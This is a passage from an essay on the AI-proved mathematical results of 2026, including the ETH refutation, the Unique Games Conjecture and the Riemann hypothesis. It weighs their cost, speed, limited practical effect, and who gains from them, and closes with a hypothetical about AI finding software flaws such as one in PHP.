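These prices probably leave out the failures. If each of OpenAI's failed attempts cost as much as a successful one, each result cost about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap. tasmin thinks a model could write up one of tasmin's unfinished proofs for about $200, while another mathematician would need three to six months. At a salary of $100,000 a year, those months would cost $25,000 to $50,000.

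Low prices could weaken the hold that sponsors have always had over mathematicians. Turing's section needed the prime minister's help to get enough typists, but a small company can afford thousands of dollars for a proof. So far, outsiders can't buy the best systems. Both the OpenAI model behind the October results and the Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm were internal research models, so their makers decided which problems they worked on.

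Speed helps most when an answer soon loses its value. The Germans changed their Enigma settings every day, and traders lose an edge once others find it. Speed helps less when people are the bottleneck. If RAND's analysts had finished their calculations about bomber bases in an afternoon, they would still have had to give around ninety briefings.

Understanding a proof can also take much longer than finding it. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009. For the next few weeks, she spent nearly all her time trying to understand the proof, with help from other leading experts and from GPT-6 Astra. When she lectured on it for three hours on 4 November, she still did not reach one of its main parts, according to Aaronson (2026) in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*.

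### Memory and the wish for a quiet life

Anyone who wants to work on certain kinds of symmetry first has to learn a large theory that took generations to develop. tasmin points out that every person is born knowing none of it and eventually dies, while a language model has to learn it only once, and then every copy has it.

People are also slow to share what they know. Rejewski worked out how the Enigma keyboard connected to the wheels more than six years before Britain's codebreakers learned it from the Poles. Two copies of an AI with the same notes would not have lost that time, but they would have shared any mistake in the notes, just as bombes running the same crib (a guess at part of the message) would all fail if the crib was wrong.

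Copies of a language model don't automatically share everything they discover, because a model usually learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless its developers save notes for it or train it on the text. Whoever controls that process can learn from everyone who uses the system. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the drafts or had access to them. OpenAI told him that it did not look up user data but did not answer his question about training. There is no public evidence that the model learned from the drafts, but Rejewski and Thorp never had to worry that their tools might pass their work to a competitor.

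A shared memory can also help an AI system's owner keep secrets. Simons relied on hundreds of employees to keep Medallion's methods secret. A model can't resign and join another firm, although a thief who copied its files would get all the secrets at once.

An AI also doesn't need time off, so its owner can run it all night, whereas some of the gifted participants in SMPY would not work full time even in an ideal job. If mathematicians lack power mainly because they are unwilling rather than unable to gain it, the human record badly understates what such an owner could do. Long hours won't help much if the main reason is inability.

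Mathematicians can also refuse to work for a particular sponsor. tasmin calls on them to stop collaborating with AI companies and thinks these companies still depend on them for technical knowledge, checking and writing up. The companies may soon depend on them less, because a model can now turn a proof into checkable form in 17 hours.

Today's models may have some human habits. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that AlphaEvolve seemed to give better results when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and that his team didn't know why. Perhaps the underlying model learned this from human writing, in which people who are encouraged often do better. A system trained only on proofs would be less likely to have such quirks.

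### Today's AI mathematicians are general models

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's general language model, to write computer programs, which it then improves by trial and error. While it was working on a card-shuffling problem, its output described the next idea as "a 'Crazy Ivan' maneuver", a sharp turn that submarines make to check for pursuers, best known from a Tom Clancy novel. An AI trained only on mathematics would have no information about submarines.

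The other systems are general too. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a question that had been open for 42 years, proving that a well-known method for finding the lowest point of a function always works. ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs, so he saved the correct parts and fed them back. He had a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full proof a few days later. Ryu then took leave from his university to work at OpenAI.

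So the systems of 2026 don't test what a mathematics-only AI could do. If one of them helps someone break into a bank, we can't attribute that to its skill at proofs, because it can also write code and hold a conversation. These systems are better evidence of a mathematics-only AI's limits, because a theorem is equally useful whether a general model or a narrow one proved it. If the published theorems from general models have had little effect outside mathematics, the same theorems from a narrower system would have had no more.

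Even with these general systems, people often had to notice what was useful. The mathematicians who gave AlphaEvolve the shuffling problem wanted to maximize a certain quantity. When they studied its program, they realized it had found enormous high-dimensional cubes, a structure that mathematicians had overlooked for 50 years.

### What the theorems of 2026 changed

AI moved beyond the human range very quickly. In February 2026, AI systems attempted ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof and solved just over half. The Riemann hypothesis concerns zeros that all lie in a vertical strip, and in October, OpenAI's model proved that none of them are in the outer eighth on either side. Humans had ruled out only a narrowing sliver. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether a proof of the full hypothesis was still several years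 away. He replied that you couldn't be sure of such things anymore, and he woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

These problems, like the level 10 problems in Grace's footnote, were ones nobody could solve, so they are the first real evidence of how much the answers to such problems help whoever has them.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) sounds like the most practical. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices, and the hypothesis held that no method could avoid a number of steps that grows like 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm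 needs only about

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, where *O* hides a constant. As *n* grows, this eventually becomes smaller than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for any *c*.

But the saving appears only in enormous puzzles. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent is still exactly *n* at 65,536 variables, so there is no saving. It falls to half of *n* only at 2<sup>256</sup> variables, roughly a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real algorithm is worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from its settings that even the faster version tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. It therefore does nothing new on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory.

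A fast method for 3-SAT would matter for breaking ciphers, because a codebreaker can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT problem. Szeider doesn't discuss ciphers, but the same limit must apply to them. Attacking a 128-bit key with OpenAI's algorithm would be no faster than trying the keys one by one, and probably much slower. His calculation covers only OpenAI's algorithm, and other researchers have since posted simpler ones. Nobody seems to have used any of them on a real cipher.

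The refutation also doesn't help with some useful problems that look similar, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because converting them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation mostly affected theorists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many existing algorithms were nearly the best possible. Fortnow notes that those conclusions may still be true even though the argument for them has failed.

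The other results have had similarly little practical effect. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists some of those released on 6 October.

| Result | What it means | Practical effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | For many problems, finding slightly better approximate answers is as hard as finding exact ones | Tells programmers where not to look for improvements |
| L = BPL | Random choices add no real power to programs with very little memory | None apparent; few experts had doubted it |
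| Multiplying whole numbers | A step count that had looked like the minimum since the 1960s is not the minimum | A negligible saving |
| Multiplying matrices | The work grows like *n*<sup>9/4</sup> for an *n*-by-*n* grid | None known |

The new method for multiplying whole numbers replaces a factor of log *n* with log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. With that exponent, the method would save about one step in three trillion for numbers with a billion digits, even if it had no extra overhead.

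The October release contained a similarly tiny improvement to the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly. Engineers have spent sixty years tuning the old method, so they have no reason to switch.

Matrix multiplication could matter much more, because neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the usual method takes about a trillion steps. A method whose step count grew like *n*<sup>9/4</sup>, with the same overhead, would take a billion. The earlier record-holders had so much overhead that nobody uses them, and the new method may too. On 24 November OpenAI also proved that no method can have an exponent smaller than 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP. The proof is an extraordinary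 achievement, but its only use to programmers is as a limit on how much faster matrix multiplication can get.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis hasn't weakened encryption either, although the hypothesis is about prime numbers and some widely used ciphers depend on large primes. Nearly all experts already believed the hypothesis, so anyone with an attack that worked if it was true could have run the attack without waiting for a proof. Leech and colleagues rate the practicality of October's partial result as "none". The result lets some algorithms, such as one for testing whether a number is prime, work without random choices, but the versions that use them were already fast.

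People also overestimate these results. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used a Claude model to prove a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. A computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones was dead. Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only one kind of advantage, which most experts had never expected. The proof doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which is the reason quantum computers threaten today's encryption.

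There are three reasons not to read too much into this record. Two months is a short time, since engineers often take years to find a use for a theorem. OpenAI also chose problems that mathematicians found important, and none were requested by a sponsor who needed the answer. Finally, anyone who found a practical way to break a cipher would have good reasons to keep it quiet. In December, technology firms were rumored to have sped up encryption upgrades after hearing of an unpublished AI result. If the rumor is true, this would be the most important effect of AI mathematics so far, and no list of published theorems would include the result behind it.

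The AI companies have gained the most from the published results. They published the proofs, which any rival can use, but they kept the models and got the publicity. tasmin complains that every announcement enriches their shareholders. The companies have also hired some of the mathematicians, including Ryu.

### Flaws in software

AI could have a much faster effect through software than through theorems. A large share of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. Security researchers could, for example, use a general AI model to check PHP's own code and find a flaw that would let an intruder take over any site running PHP.

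Such a discovery could go through all four steps in days. Website owners always want to know about flaws like this, so nobody would have to think of the problem. Someone who understands the flaw can quickly turn it into an instrument by writing an attack or a repair. PHP's maintainers have the authority to issue the repair, and site owners could install it without having to persuade a general or a cabinet.

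If the repair came before any attack, website owners and their users would gain most, because they would avoid break-ins. PHP is free, so its maintainers could not charge for the fix, and the researchers would probably gain mainly in reputation. But if word of the flaw leaked early, attackers could exploit it on every site that had not yet installed the repair.

Mathematical skill alone would probably not be enough to find the flaw. Looking for a flaw in a program is somewhat like looking for a gap in a proof, but an auditor also has to know what the program is for and what an intruder might try. A mathematics-only AI could do part of the work if someone first specified precisely what PHP should never allow. People using general models can skip most of that specification.

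If an intelligence agency found the same flaw first, the agency would gain instead. It could tell nobody and read private data on websites around the world for as long as the flaw stayed secret. Britain similarly kept reading Enigma messages because the Germans went on trusting the machine.
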